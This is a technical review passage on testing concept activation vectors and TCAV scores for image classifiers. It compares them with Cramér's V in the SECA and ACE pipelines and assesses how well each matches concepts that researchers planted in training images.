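Averaging scores over s independent runs is more reliable because the mean has 1/s of the variance of a single run. When the researchers divided 2,000 random images into more and more separate negative sets, the variance of the mean score kept falling. They therefore recommend many runs with a modest number of images each for ranking concepts. For uses that need a stable direction, such as steering a model by adding the CAV to its activations, they recommend using all the images to compute one CAV by subtraction. Doubling the number of runs increased computing time by a factor of about 1.5.

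If a concept's TCAV score has a standard deviation of 0.2 across runs, the mean of 20 runs has a standard error of about 0.045. Two concepts with mean scores of 0.80 and 0.75 would still be too close to rank with confidence.

Dividing the images also has a drawback, because under the normal model in *α-TCAV*, smaller sets move the expected score towards 0.5. A hundred runs of 20 images would give a steadier score than 20 runs of 100, but the score would also be closer to 0.5. A ranking should therefore use the same number of images per run for every concept.

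The analysis holds the concept examples fixed, so it does not cover how the choice of examples affects the score. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that CAVs for the same concept can point in quite different directions when the examples come from different image collections. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) includes variation from the choice of examples by drawing new concept examples and new random images for each of 20 runs. It had 142 to 448 images for each expert-labelled concept and used 60 per run. An analyst with only 50 examples of a concept in total could not vary them much between runs.

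### Different layers, different scores

CAVs from different layers usually have different lengths and cannot be compared entry by entry. Nicolson and colleagues compare their effects instead. Let f be the part of the network that turns an earlier layer's activations a₁ into a later layer's activations a₂. The CAVs v₁ and v₂ are consistent if, for every input,

f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

Adding the concept at the earlier layer and running the network forward gives the same result as adding it at the later layer.

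Such pairs of vectors are unlikely to exist in practice. The equation requires f(a₁ + v₁) − f(a₁) to be the same for every input, so f must have the same slopes before and after the step. Only a linear function, or a linear function plus one that repeats exactly with every step of v₁, has this property.

Networks commonly use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Suppose v₁ adds 1 to some activation. If the activation was 2, ReLU's output rises from 2 to 3, but if it was −3, the output stays at 0. No single v₂ can add 1 in one case and 0 in the other.

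Nicolson and colleagues measured how far the two sides of the equation differed for "striped" in ResNet-50. The difference was smaller for CAVs of stripes than for CAVs of random images, but it was not 0. Optimising v₂ to minimise the difference did not remove it either. They suspect that different layers represent different aspects of the same concept. The pictures they generated to match the CAVs for "car" showed box-like shapes for earlier layers and recognisable sections of cars for later ones.

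Inconsistent CAVs can still give TCAV scores that agree, because the score uses only the signs of the sensitivities. To see whether the scores conflict, Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a dataset of computer-generated drawings. Each drawing contains four objects that vary in colour, shape and texture. The classes are combinations of these properties, such as "solid red squares", so the researchers know which concepts define each class.

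For "solid red squares", the concept "cross" scored above the random baseline at the fourth convolutional layer and below it at the fifth. The linear classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate at every layer tested, so badly trained CAVs don't obviously explain the difference. The lower score is more plausible, since every cross in a drawing leaves one fewer place for a solid red square. An analyst who tested only the fourth layer would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion.

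The researchers also found conflicts between layers when they used photographs. In ResNet-50, stripes appeared to count in favour of the classes "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer, but at earlier layers the classes appeared not to be sensitive to stripes. The accuracy for "striped" was above 96% at all of these layers.

To measure how common such disagreement is, they defined a layer consistency score:

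consistency = | 2 × (share of layers with a TCAV score above the random baseline) − 1 |

The value is 1 if all layers fall on the same side of the baseline and 0 if they are evenly split. If six of eight layers are above it, the value is 0.5. The mean was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of 16 concepts and six classes in ResNet-50. The layers were evenly split in only 5.5% of cases in Elements and 2.1% in ResNet-50, but the value was 0.5 or less in 23% and 14% of cases, respectively.

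These figures probably understate the problem for rankings. A concept that scores 0.55 at one layer and 0.95 at another counts as perfectly consistent, although it could move from the bottom of a list to the top.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs at several layers. This can show that TCAV scores conflict between layers, but not always which score to trust. In a network that they trained to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, the concept "ruler" scored above the baseline at one layer and below it at a later one. The two sets of CAVs differed in accuracy by less than 1%, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer either result.

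### Entangled concepts

Two concepts are entangled if the CAV for one also separates examples of the other from the remaining images. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with three versions of Elements. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was.

They compared CAVs using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. They compared only CAVs trained against different random sets, so that a shared negative set would not affect the result. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

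The concept "red" had a misleadingly high score for the class "striped triangles" in the second version, where the similarity was small. In the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers.

A small overlap can be enough because the TCAV score ignores magnitude. Suppose the CAV for "red" is

v_red = 0.28 × v_triangle + 0.96 × u

where u is a direction perpendicular to v_triangle that has no effect on the class logit. The sensitivity to "red" is then 0.28 times the sensitivity to "triangle". If the sensitivity to "triangle" is 2, the sensitivity to "red" is 0.56. Both have the same sign for every input, so the two concepts have identical TCAV scores. Averaging the sensitivities would at least have ranked "red" lower.

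The network's perfect accuracy on striped triangles is good evidence that it could recognise triangles of other colours, but it may still have used red as additional evidence for a triangle. In the second version of Elements, red would never have wrongly indicated a triangle. Drawings with striped red squares would be a stronger test.

Concepts that exclude each other can also be entangled. The CAVs for red, green and blue often had negative similarities to one another, so the CAV for "red" also partly represented "not green" and "not blue". A high score for "red" may therefore partly reflect a network's response to the absence of other colours.

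### When the negative set changes the concept

The negative set can change the meaning of a CAV, as the melanoma network shows. Nicolson and colleagues used images that experts had labelled for features such as regular and irregular streaks, with 70 examples per concept. With random images as the negative set, the classifiers for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate, and guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the researchers instead used images without the feature.

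The new CAVs had a different problem. "Regular vascular structures" was most similar to its opposite, "irregular vascular structures", and its similarity to every other concept was zero or negative. This pattern did not appear with random negative sets. The likely cause is that the two opposites shared a negative set. If the analyst subtracts average activations, the two CAVs before scaling are

v_regular = mean(regular) − mean(absent)

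v_irregular = mean(irregular) − mean(absent)

Both therefore partly represent whether vascular structures are present. The evidence for this is the pattern of results, since the similarity itself was only 0.11.

Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores, although many of the scores were consistent across layers and irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as doctors would expect. An analyst who checked only whether the scores were stable and medically plausible would probably have accepted them.

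Comparing regular examples directly with irregular ones, as relative TCAV does, would remove the shared term. The score would then show only whether the class responds more to regular than to irregular structures.

### Position and background

A CAV can also represent a concept in a particular part of the image. When the activations form a grid, each position has its own entries in the CAV. If every example of "striped" has stripes on the left, the classifier can put most of its weight on the left side of the grid.

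Nicolson and colleagues reshape the CAV into a grid and calculate the length of the vector at each position, which they call the spatial norm. Positions with a norm near 0 contribute almost nothing to the sensitivity. When the concept examples came from all over the image, the average norm over 30 CAVs was nearly uniform across positions, but individual CAVs had uneven patterns that depended on the random images.

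They then tested a version of Elements in which some classes depended on location. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs trained on stripes on the left had high scores, but the scores of CAVs trained on stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from the random baseline. An analyst whose examples all had stripes on the right could therefore miss a concept that defines the class. Comparing CAVs trained on different locations can also show whether a network responds to a concept differently depending on where it appears.

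In the melanoma network, the CAV for "dark borders" gave most weight to the top of the image. Flipping the example images at random improved the accuracy of the CAVs and made scores for possible confounders such as rulers and dark borders significant at more layers. But the spatial norms changed little, so the flips did not fully correct the uneven weighting.

Backgrounds can affect a concept vector in a similar way. In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. They tested seven networks and more than 50 concepts, using vectors that mark where a concept appears in an image rather than CAVs that classify whole images. They then measured how much the region marked by each vector overlapped with the object's true outline.

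The overlap for boats was 14% higher on water scenes than on arbitrary backgrounds and 38% lower on scenes with machinery. The increase on water suggests that the vector for "boat" partly represents water. But the overlap was also 18% higher on fields, so some backgrounds may make objects easier to separate. Although street signs normally stand by roads, they were harder to locate on road scenes, where the overlap was about 10% lower.

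The researchers also trained new vectors on examples with randomised backgrounds. These vectors pointed in clearly different directions from the original ones and worked better on new backgrounds, with little or no loss on the original photographs. One new background per example provided most of the benefit.

Schwalbe and colleagues did not compute TCAV scores, so their results do not show how much randomising the backgrounds would change a concept ranking. It should still help, because a CAV can pick up the background as well as the object, and randomising the backgrounds makes the CAV represent the object better. Repeated runs with the same photographs would reproduce the same bias. However, the analyst needs the outline of each object, which is harder to obtain than a set of example images.

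### E-TCAV: a steadier CAV and a shortcut

Aslam and colleagues developed E-TCAV to make TCAV scores faster to compute and more stable. They attribute much of the variation between runs to the linear classifier. A support vector machine depends heavily on the few examples closest to its boundary, so replacing some random images can change the CAV's direction considerably. They instead use SignalCAV, which measures how each activation varies with the concept label. With two labels, present and absent, SignalCAV gives the same direction as the difference between the two groups' average activations, so every example affects the result but no single one has much influence.

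In ResNet-50, this reduced the average standard deviation of the TCAV scores from 0.27 to 0.11 for skin lesions and from 0.13 to 0.05 for ImageNet photographs. For a dataset of geometric shapes, it stayed at about 0.12. The improvement agrees with *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, where subtraction gave the most stable CAVs for a given computing time on tabular data.

A stable CAV can still represent the wrong thing. If every photograph of a boat includes water, subtracting the average activation of the comparison examples from that of the boat photographs gives a very stable direction that represents water as well as boats.

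At the penultimate layer, the sensitivity is the same for every input, so each CAV scores 0 or 1. Aslam and colleagues also use this property in E-TCAV to replace all the gradient calculations with one multiplication of the CAV by the class weights. They use the result as an estimate for the other layers near the end of the network. In their tests, this saved between 13% and 32% of the computing time.

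To check the estimate, they calculated the agreement between two layers as

agreement = average over concepts of (1 − |difference between the two TCAV scores|)

Agreement with the penultimate layer was above 0.75 in most cases. A threshold of 0.75 is fairly weak when many scores are close to 0 or 1. If three of four concepts have identical scores at two layers and the fourth scores 0 at one layer and 1 at the other, the agreement is still 0.75.

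ImageNet gave some of the poorest results. For ResNet-50, the agreement with the penultimate layer was:

| Layer, from latest to earliest | SignalCAV | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| layer4.2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| layer4.1 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| layer4.0 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| layer3.5 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| layer3.4 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Aslam and colleagues recommend the support vector machine for such data because it gives better agreement, although its CAV is less stable. Even with this method, the estimate is poor for the two earliest layers.

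The perfect agreement at layer4.2 follows from the algebra, so it is not evidence that the layers represent the concept in the same way. Only averaging over positions and a linear step come after this layer. With the subtraction method and the same example images, the sensitivity must therefore have the same sign before and after the averaging.

Aslam and colleagues cite their experiment with neckties and hair colour as evidence that SignalCAV finds the right direction. The necktie concept scored 1 for the non-blonde class at every layer they tested. Over 99% of the blonde people in the dataset wear no necktie, so a network might treat neckties as evidence against blonde hair. However, the researchers inferred this from the data and did not measure whether the network used neckties.

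The skin-lesion results are even harder to interpret because the negative set consisted of images labelled "absent", and Nicolson and colleagues had found that this kind of negative set could change what the CAVs mean.

E-TCAV therefore makes scores more stable and faster to compute, but there is little evidence that it makes them more accurate. It is also poorly suited to ranking concepts, because scores at the penultimate layer are often tied.

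### GCAV: one vector for all layers

*GCAV* (2025) addresses the conflict between layers by combining their CAVs into one global vector per concept. Each layer has its own autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, which converts that layer's CAVs to a common length. Contrastive learning then aligns the vectors for the same concept across layers, and an attention-based network learns how to combine them. To compute TCAV scores, the method converts the global vector back into a direction at each layer and counts positive sensitivities as usual.

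Training the merging network minimises both the variance of the TCAV scores across layers and the difference between the reconstructed and original CAVs. Lower variance is therefore a direct result of the training objective, so it is not independent evidence that the scores are right.

For the concept "human" and the class "groom", the method reduced the score's standard deviation across layers from 0.175 to 0.056. The mean score also rose from 0.33 to 0.43, and the comparison does not show which mean better reflects the network's use of the concept. When the researchers removed the requirement that the CAVs resemble the originals, the scores converged to about 0.5 at every layer, which made them steady but uninformative about the concept.

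Merging scores across layers can also hide a real difference if the layers represent different aspects of a concept. For "cross" in Elements, combining a positive result at one layer with a negative result at the next could give a score near 0.5, which would suggest no consistent influence. Reporting each layer's original score beside the merged one would show the disagreement.

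## Why do the two measures put the same concepts in a different order?

Cramér's V and the TCAV score can order the same concepts differently because V depends on how a concept's frequency differs between predicted classes, while the TCAV score is computed from the output for one class. A concept that is equally common in every class has a V of 0, but its TCAV score can be 1. Balayn and colleagues printed both kinds of score in one table, but the concepts differed as well as the measures.

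### One table, two pipelines

The table covers the fish and vehicle networks and gives a rank and a "Cramer's or TCAV value" for each entry. The V values belong to the concepts that annotators labelled for SECA. The TCAV values belong to clusters of image patches that ACE found. These are some of the entries for the vehicle networks:

| Network | SECA concepts, with V | ACE clusters, with TCAV score |
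|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | light 0.61; cross 0.39; road 0.32 | grey-road OR car_side OR car_inside 1.0; letters 0.98; white-back 0.91 |
| Pre-trained | stripe 0.50; white 0.20 | orange OR red 1.0; black-chassis 0.69; tire 0.15; orange-letters OR red-letters 0.01 |

The V of 0.61 for "light" and the TCAV score of 0.01 for the orange or red letters come from different networks, so comparing them would not show the effect of the measure alone.

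ACE shows ten example patches for each cluster but doesn't name it, so Balayn and colleagues named the clusters themselves. They kept a cluster if its p-value was below 0.05 and they could recognise the same thing in at least five of the ten patches. This left out some highly ranked clusters that they could not name. Many of the names contain "OR" because the patches were mixed. The cluster with a TCAV score of 1.0 contains the sides and interiors of vehicles as well as the road, so its score and the road's V of 0.32 are not for the same concept.

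The researchers could have run TCAV on "light" and "road" directly. They didn't because TCAV needs example images for every concept, and they considered the effect of choosing those examples outside the scope of their study. Their table therefore compares two pipelines that find concepts in different ways, and doesn't show how the two measures would rank the same list.

### How ACE finds its concepts

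*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced ACE so that people would not have to choose concepts and collect examples of them. ACE starts with images of a single class, 50 in the original experiments. It divides each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the segments range from textures to whole objects. It resizes every segment to fit the network's input and records the activations at one layer. K-means clustering sorts the segments into 25 groups with similar activations, and ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to the centre of each group. It discards groups that are too rare, uses the remaining groups as concept examples for TCAV, and ranks these concepts by their TCAV scores.

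One class can have several clusters for what people would call one concept. Ghorbani and colleagues found separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny ocean, all with similarly high scores. They could not tell whether the network represents these surfaces differently or whether ACE should have merged them.

ACE's rule for discarding rare groups of segments helps to explain why ACE and SECA list such different concepts. ACE keeps a group if its segments come from more than half of the images, or from more than a quarter if there are also more segments than images. A sticker that appears on 10 of 50 ambulances fails both conditions, and a third rule would keep it only if the group had more than 100 segments. Wheels pass easily, and ACE never checks whether they are just as common in other classes. SECA's chi-squared test removes the wheels and keeps the sticker. The two pipelines would therefore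 produce different lists even if they ranked concepts with the same measure.

### A shared range with different meanings

Both measures run from 0 to 1, but a concept with no relation to the class has a V of about 0 and a TCAV score of about 0.5. The V of 0.61 for "light" was the highest in its list, but a TCAV score of 0.61 would be weak, because a small step towards the concept would not raise the logit for 39% of the images.

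The measures also treat negative relations differently. V is equally high whether a concept favours a class or counts against it, while sorting by the raw TCAV score puts the most consistent negative influences last. In ACE's list for the pre-trained vehicle network, "black-chassis" is third with 0.69 and "orange-letters OR red-letters" is last with 0.01. If the list were sorted by distance from 0.5, the letters would share second place and the chassis would be last. Orange or red letters may well count against "van", but the table does not give the class for each ACE score.

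This omission matters because a TCAV score covers one class, whereas V covers all of them. In the fish task, a single V for "lobster claw" summarises how the concept varies across the predictions "lobster", "shark" and "tench", while TCAV would need three scores. A difference in class could also explain why the pre-trained vehicle network has a score of 1.0 for "black-tire OR gray-tire" and 0.15 for "tire", since one cluster may come from ambulances and the other from vans.

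Finally, V depends on how often a concept occurs, but the TCAV formula does not take into account whether the concept is present in the examples it scores. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) calculated the correlation between TCAV scores and the true share of each class's examples that contain the concept. It was 0.60 for handwritten digits, 0.74 for heartbeat recordings and 0.52 for birds.

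Crabbé and van der Schaar treat the mismatch as a fault of TCAV. Their own score, which had correlations of 0.86 to 1.00 with concept frequency, is the share of a class's images whose activations fall in a region typical of the concept. That share is close to an estimate of the concept's frequency, so the high correlation is expected. TCAV measures sensitivity, so its scores can differ from frequency without being wrong.

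Some of the TCAV results look like errors, such as an apparent link between yellow wings and the American crow. The scores come from the penultimate layer, and the linear classifiers behind CAVs were less accurate than the researchers' curved alternative, especially in late layers. Poor CAVs may therefore explain part of the mismatch between the rankings.

### Four concepts in opposite orders

The two measures can rank concepts differently even when the concepts, network and images are the same. Suppose a network classifies 150 images as ambulances and 150 as vans, and an analyst calculates each concept's V and its TCAV score for "ambulance".

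| Concept | Predicted ambulances with it | Predicted vans with it | V | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashing light | 90 | 15 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Blue sky | 105 | 45 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Rare sticker | 30 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Wheels | 140 | 140 | 0 | 1.0 |

By V, the order is light, sky, sticker, wheels. By TCAV score, it is wheels, sticker, light, sky. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement between two orders, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed:

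ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of concepts and d is the difference between a concept's two ranks. The differences are −2 for the light, −2 for the sky, 1 for the sticker and 3 for the wheels. Their squares add up to 18, so ρ is 1 − 108/60, or −0.8. Ranking the concepts by how far their TCAV scores are from 0.5 would give the same result, because none of the four scores is below 0.5.

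Both measures give the flashing light a high value, so its fall from first place to third is not a real disagreement. The network predicts "ambulance" much more often when a light is present, and a small step towards "light" would raise the ambulance logit for nine images in ten.

The two measures differ most clearly for the sky. Its V is useful for knowing which photographs the network classifies as ambulances, since the network classifies 70% of those with a blue sky that way. The TCAV score comes closer to measuring what the network responds to. It gives no evidence of a consistent response to the sky, although the sky could still have strong effects that differ in direction between images.

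V is low for the sticker because the concept is rare, and 120 of the 150 predicted ambulances lack it. TCAV includes those 120 images and measures whether a small step towards "sticker" would raise their ambulance logits too. The TCAV score is more relevant to an auditor who worries that someone could put the sticker on a van, although only a test with real stickers would show whether the prediction changes.

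The wheels are first by one measure and last by the other. Seeing wheels in a photograph gives no help in guessing whether the network will predict "ambulance" or "van", so a V of 0 is correct. The TCAV score is also correct, because a step towards "wheels" would raise the ambulance logit every time. It leaves open whether the van logit would rise just as much. (If wheels were visible in all 300 images, V would not even exist, because the formula would divide 0 by 0.)

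### Are shared concepts important?

Balayn and colleagues would consider TCAV's ranking of the wheels a flaw. They criticise ACE for mainly finding concepts that a network relies on for every class. They call these concepts "not discriminative" and give wheels as an example. In SECA, such concepts are identified by frequency counts.

Their pedestrian photographs contain a real case. Annotators recorded a grey background in 22% of the images of women and 30% of the images of men. With equally large classes, this gives a V of about 0.09, which is not significant for 300 images. ACE's cluster "gray-sidewalk" had a TCAV score of at least 0.97 for women and between 0.6 and 0.8 for men. The cluster and the annotated concept are not identical, but as with the wheels, there is almost no association and the scores for both classes are above 0.5.

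Ghorbani and colleagues instead define a concept as important if its presence is necessary for correctly predicting the images of a class, regardless of what other classes contain. In their experiments, the tyre was among the four most important concepts for "police van", along with the police logo. Other vehicles have tyres too, but a network with 1,000 classes must also tell vans from fish and furniture. The pre-trained vehicle network in SECA's experiments had learned from the same collection, ImageNet, so it may need wheels to recognise a vehicle at all, which a sample of only ambulances and vans cannot show.

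The TCAV score does not measure necessity either, so Ghorbani and colleagues tested for it by removing concepts from images. When they removed the five highest-ranked concepts, the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. This is good evidence that the top five matter together, but it does not show that the network needs the tyre if the logo is still there.

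A concept can also be shared by some classes and not others. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which looks for concepts across all classes at once, reports a concept common to rabbits, squirrels and weasels: an oval head with large round eyes. It can separate these three classes from lions, though not from each other, so its V over all the classes would be above 0. The paper describes such shared concepts as useful for interpreting the model.

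Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, support one part of SECA's position. They argue that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the true label. Otherwise, a doctor who sees an unrelated feature at the top of a list may wrongly reject a good model. But they also show that the best possible model may need features with no such association.

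In one example from Haufe and colleagues, a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and must recover a target y that is independent of x₂. The first input is x₁ = y − x₂, so adding the two inputs gives y exactly. If y is 1 and x₂ is 3, then x₁ is −2 and the sum is 1. The model needs x₂ to correct x₁, and raising x₂ alone would always raise the output. A score based on the share of positive slopes would therefore be 1, even though x₂ has no association with the output. Haufe and colleagues call x₂ a suppressor variable and suggest that lighting or weather could be suppressors in photographs.

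The example also makes it harder to say what "the model uses x₂" means. In the data, x₂ never changes alone. Whenever it rises, x₁ falls and the output stays the same. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) therefore distinguishes two definitions of importance, one based on influence on the model's decision and the other on a statistical relation to the target.

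Ranking concepts by V, as SECA does, is reasonable for an auditor who wants to know what makes the network predict "ambulance" instead of "van". It is a poor choice for a developer who wants to know what will happen when snow hides the wheels, because V does not measure the effect of hiding a concept. A high TCAV score for wheels is only a reason to test that effect by hiding the wheels in some photographs.

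In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) separate these questions as "why P?" and "why P rather than Q?". To answer the second, they measure how much each concept contributes to the margin, the logit of one class minus the logit of another. They tested this on a network that often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. Several concepts raised both logits, so their effects partly cancelled in the margin. One concept that was important for "beagle" in general mattered much less for telling the two breeds apart. It favoured "beagle" more clearly over the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often. Whether a concept is discriminative therefore depends on the alternative class.

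An analyst can make the same change to TCAV by taking the gradient of the margin. Suppose the sensitivity to "wheels" is 2.0 for "ambulance" in every image, while for "van" it is 1.9 in half the images and 2.1 in the rest. The ordinary TCAV score is 1 for "ambulance", but the score for the margin is 0.5. If the sensitivity for "van" were 2.1 in every image, the margin score would be 0, which looks like a strong result even though the two sensitivities differ by only 0.1. The analyst should therefore also report the average difference in sensitivity.

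*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) supports the related change of explaining the softmax probability instead of the logit, because the probability is more closely connected to the prediction. With two classes, the probability depends only on the margin, so each sensitivity has the same sign under both changes.

### How to compare the measures fairly

A fair comparison uses one network and one list of concepts, after merging near-duplicates such as the three kinds of ocean. Annotators should label each concept in the whole image. If they label only the salient areas, as in SECA, the saliency maps affect V but not the TCAV score. The analyst can then train the CAVs on labelled examples from a separate set of images.

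The concept examples should show the concept in the same places as the images being scored do. Nicolson and colleagues found cases in ImageNet where a concept scored above the random baseline when the examples showed it in one part of the image and below the baseline when they showed it in another.

Both measures should also refer to the same class. For "ambulance", V needs a contingency table with two columns, one for images predicted as ambulances and one for all other images. The TCAV score should cover the same predicted ambulances rather than images whose true label is "ambulance". Reporting the signed phi coefficient next to the TCAV score shows whether the measures agree on direction. The analyst should rank the concepts once by V and once by the TCAV score's distance from 0.5, or from the mean score of random CAVs if that mean differs from 0.5.

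Each value also needs an interval. For V, the analyst can repeatedly draw 300 images from the sample with replacement and recalculate V. In the constructed example, the 95% interval would be about 0.30 to 0.50 for the sky and about 0.27 to 0.39 for the sticker, so their order by V is uncertain. If the two concepts swapped places, the rank correlation would change from −0.8 to −0.4. For TCAV, the interval should come from repeated runs with new concept examples and new negative sets.

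The rank correlation, ρ, is unreliable for short lists. With four concepts, two unrelated orders have a ρ of at least 0.8 or at most −0.8 a third of the time. The standard deviation of ρ for unrelated orders of n concepts is 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.58 for four concepts and 0.23 for 20. Concepts tied at a TCAV score of 1 should share the average of their ranks.

Repeating the comparison with the margin shows how much of the disagreement comes from shared concepts. If the wheels scored 0.5 for the margin and the other three scores stayed the same, the rank correlation would rise from −0.8 to about 0.2. The sky would still be second by V and at the bottom by TCAV. V measures how strongly a concept is associated with the prediction without accounting for any other concepts, which Teneggi and Sulam call marginal dependence. Their conditional test could show whether the sky still adds information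 about the prediction once the flashing light, sticker and wheels are known.

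## How well do the rankings match what a model is known to use?

Comparing two rankings shows where they disagree, but not which one is closer to what the network uses. To find out, researchers need a network whose reliance on a concept they already know. They usually create one by planting a clue, such as a line of text, in the training images, and then check whether the clue gets a high score. Cramér's V and the TCAV score have both done well in such tests, but the tests were different for each measure, and the ones for V were easy to pass.

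### SECA's planted clues

Balayn and colleagues planted clues in photographs of pedestrians. In most experiments they wrote text into the pictures. In another, they selected photographs so that every woman faced away from the camera and every man faced towards it. They trained a network on each set and took a training accuracy close to 100% as a sign that it had learned the clue. They then annotated 300 images and ranked the concepts by Cramér's V.

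| Women's pictures | Men's pictures | Highest values of V |
|---|---|---|
| date | date and time | hour 0.93; minute 0.93; hour AND minute 0.90 |
| white date | yellow date | yellow year 0.96; yellow 0.94; white 0.83 |
| date, or date, time and city | date and time, or date and city | NOT city AND NOT minute 0.50; NOT city AND NOT hour 0.49 |
| facing away | facing the camera | hair and neck, both between 0.6 and 0.7 |

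A planted concept ranked first in every text experiment, including the one where colour and time mattered only in combination. In the orientation experiment, the top concepts were the parts of a person that are easier to see from the front than from behind, or the reverse.

The experiment with dates and times gives some evidence that the ranking reflects the network and not only the photographs. Every man's picture shows both a day and a minute, so "day AND minute" would have the same V as "minute" if the saliency maps always highlighted the whole line of text. Its V is only 0.47, which would result if annotators recorded the pair in about 36% of the men's pictures and none of the women's. The corresponding figure for "minute" is about 93% of the men's pictures. The maps apparently highlighted the time, which distinguished the classes, and often left out the date, which did not. The maps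 were imperfect, because "day" alone had a V of 0.24 although every picture shows a day.

The order of the planted concepts is harder to interpret. White and yellow text were equally good clues, yet "yellow year" ranked first and "white year" sixth, with a V of 0.72. The network may have responded mainly to yellow, since one colour is enough to tell the classes apart. White text may also have been less prominent in the maps. In the experiment with cities, the top four combinations should all have the same V, so their order within the reported range of 0.45 to 0.50 is not meaningful.

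In the orientation experiment, "hair" had a V of about 0.7, whereas in the original photographs it was not significant. The researchers expected this change. Nearly all pedestrians have hair, so in the original photographs only its length was associated with the predictions, and "long hair" and "short hair" had V values between 0.4 and 0.6. When the women face away, the visible part of their heads is mostly hair, while the men's cheeks, jaws and noses are visible.

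However, the photographs changed along with the network, and "hair" could get a higher V once only the women faced away, even if the network responded to hair exactly as before. Running both networks on the same photographs would have separated the effects of the two changes. The non-significant result is also easy to misread, because a network that responds to the length of hair must respond to hair.

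### Fine-tuning and different architectures

Balayn and colleagues compared pre-trained networks with networks fine-tuned on only the classes in the task, using fish and vehicle pictures in which they had planted nothing. They expected the fine-tuned networks to rely more on backgrounds, because almost all the sharks are in the ocean and the lobsters tend to be on plates. According to the paper, water, grass, trees and plates were relevant only in the fine-tuned fish network.

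The published values support this only in part. The V for "water" rises only from 0.6 in the pre-trained network to 0.7 in the fine-tuned one. "White plate" has a V of 0.31 before fine-tuning, and "plate" has 0.35 afterwards. Grass and trees, however, appear only in the fine-tuned network's list. The researchers did not test either network on changed backgrounds, so the real change in reliance is unknown.

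Seven of SECA's ten highest-ranked concepts were the same for two architectures, Inception V3 and VGG16, but in a different order. Shark fins and tench heads were on the list for Inception V3 but not for VGG16, which had a higher value for shark heads. These differences are plausible, but nobody knows the right order for either network, so the comparison shows only that SECA's output changes with the network, not whether the changes are correct.

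### Why a planted clue favours Cramér's V

Planting a clue makes a concept coincide with a class. If the network then classifies the images well, the concept also coincides with its predictions, whether or not the network uses the concept.

Suppose a network ignores the text entirely and recognises men and women by their hair, with the same accuracy, a, for both. If every man's picture shows an hour, no woman's picture does, and annotators record every hour, then

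V = 2a − 1

"Hour" would have a V of 0.52 at the 76% accuracy Soilis reports for his pedestrian network. At 98% accuracy, its V would be 0.96, and the text would still have no effect on the predictions.

V could therefore hardly have failed in these experiments, which mainly tested an earlier step of SECA, in which the saliency maps determine what annotators record. The low value for "day AND minute" suggests that this step worked fairly well. But the annotators were the researchers who had planted the clues, and hiding the predicted class from them has little effect when the text in the picture reveals it.

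Training accuracy is also indirect evidence that a network uses the clue, because a large network can reach nearly 100% by memorising its training images. A more direct test would have been to swap the text between the classes and count the predictions that changed, much as De Santis and colleagues did with letter tags.

Balayn and colleagues acknowledge that they lack an exact ground truth for what a network learns, especially for judging whether a list is complete. By planting a clue, researchers can check whether a list includes that one concept, but not which other concepts belong on it.

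### A caption test for TCAV

Kim and colleagues added captions to pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks on them, each with a different amount of noise in the captions. Without noise, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" written on it. With 30% noise, each picture had a 30% chance of showing a random word instead, such as "rabbit". The networks could learn to use the picture, the caption or both.

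The researchers measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to estimate whether it had learned to use the picture or the caption. If accuracy stayed high, they concluded that the network used the picture. They then trained one CAV on pictures of the class and another on captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels, and compared the two TCAV scores with this estimate.

For cabs, all four networks remained accurate without captions, and the TCAV score for the picture was high in each. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions was higher for the networks trained with noisier captions, and so was the TCAV score for the picture. The cucumber result is more convincing because the score changed with the network's use of the concept, while the class and the concept stayed the same.

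The test covers only two classes and four networks, though, and the paper gives no figure for how well the scores agree with accuracy. Each comparison involves only two concepts, so a random order would be right half the time. The concept "picture of a cab" is also very close to the class "cab", so a step towards it will usually raise the cab logit. Ranking a concept such as "headlight" correctly in a list of twenty would be harder.

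Accuracy without captions may not reflect what a network does when a caption is present. In the experiment with letter tags, TCAV scores reflected accuracy without tags better than they reflected reliance on the tags. Kim and colleagues' use of accuracy without captions as the ground truth may therefore have favored TCAV, just as the planted clues favored V.

### Can people read the answer from saliency maps?

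Kim and colleagues ran a saliency-map experiment with 50 online workers, using two types of map and the networks trained with 0% and 100% noise. Each worker completed six tasks, one for each combination of class and map type. In each task, the worker looked at four pictures with their maps, then rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10.

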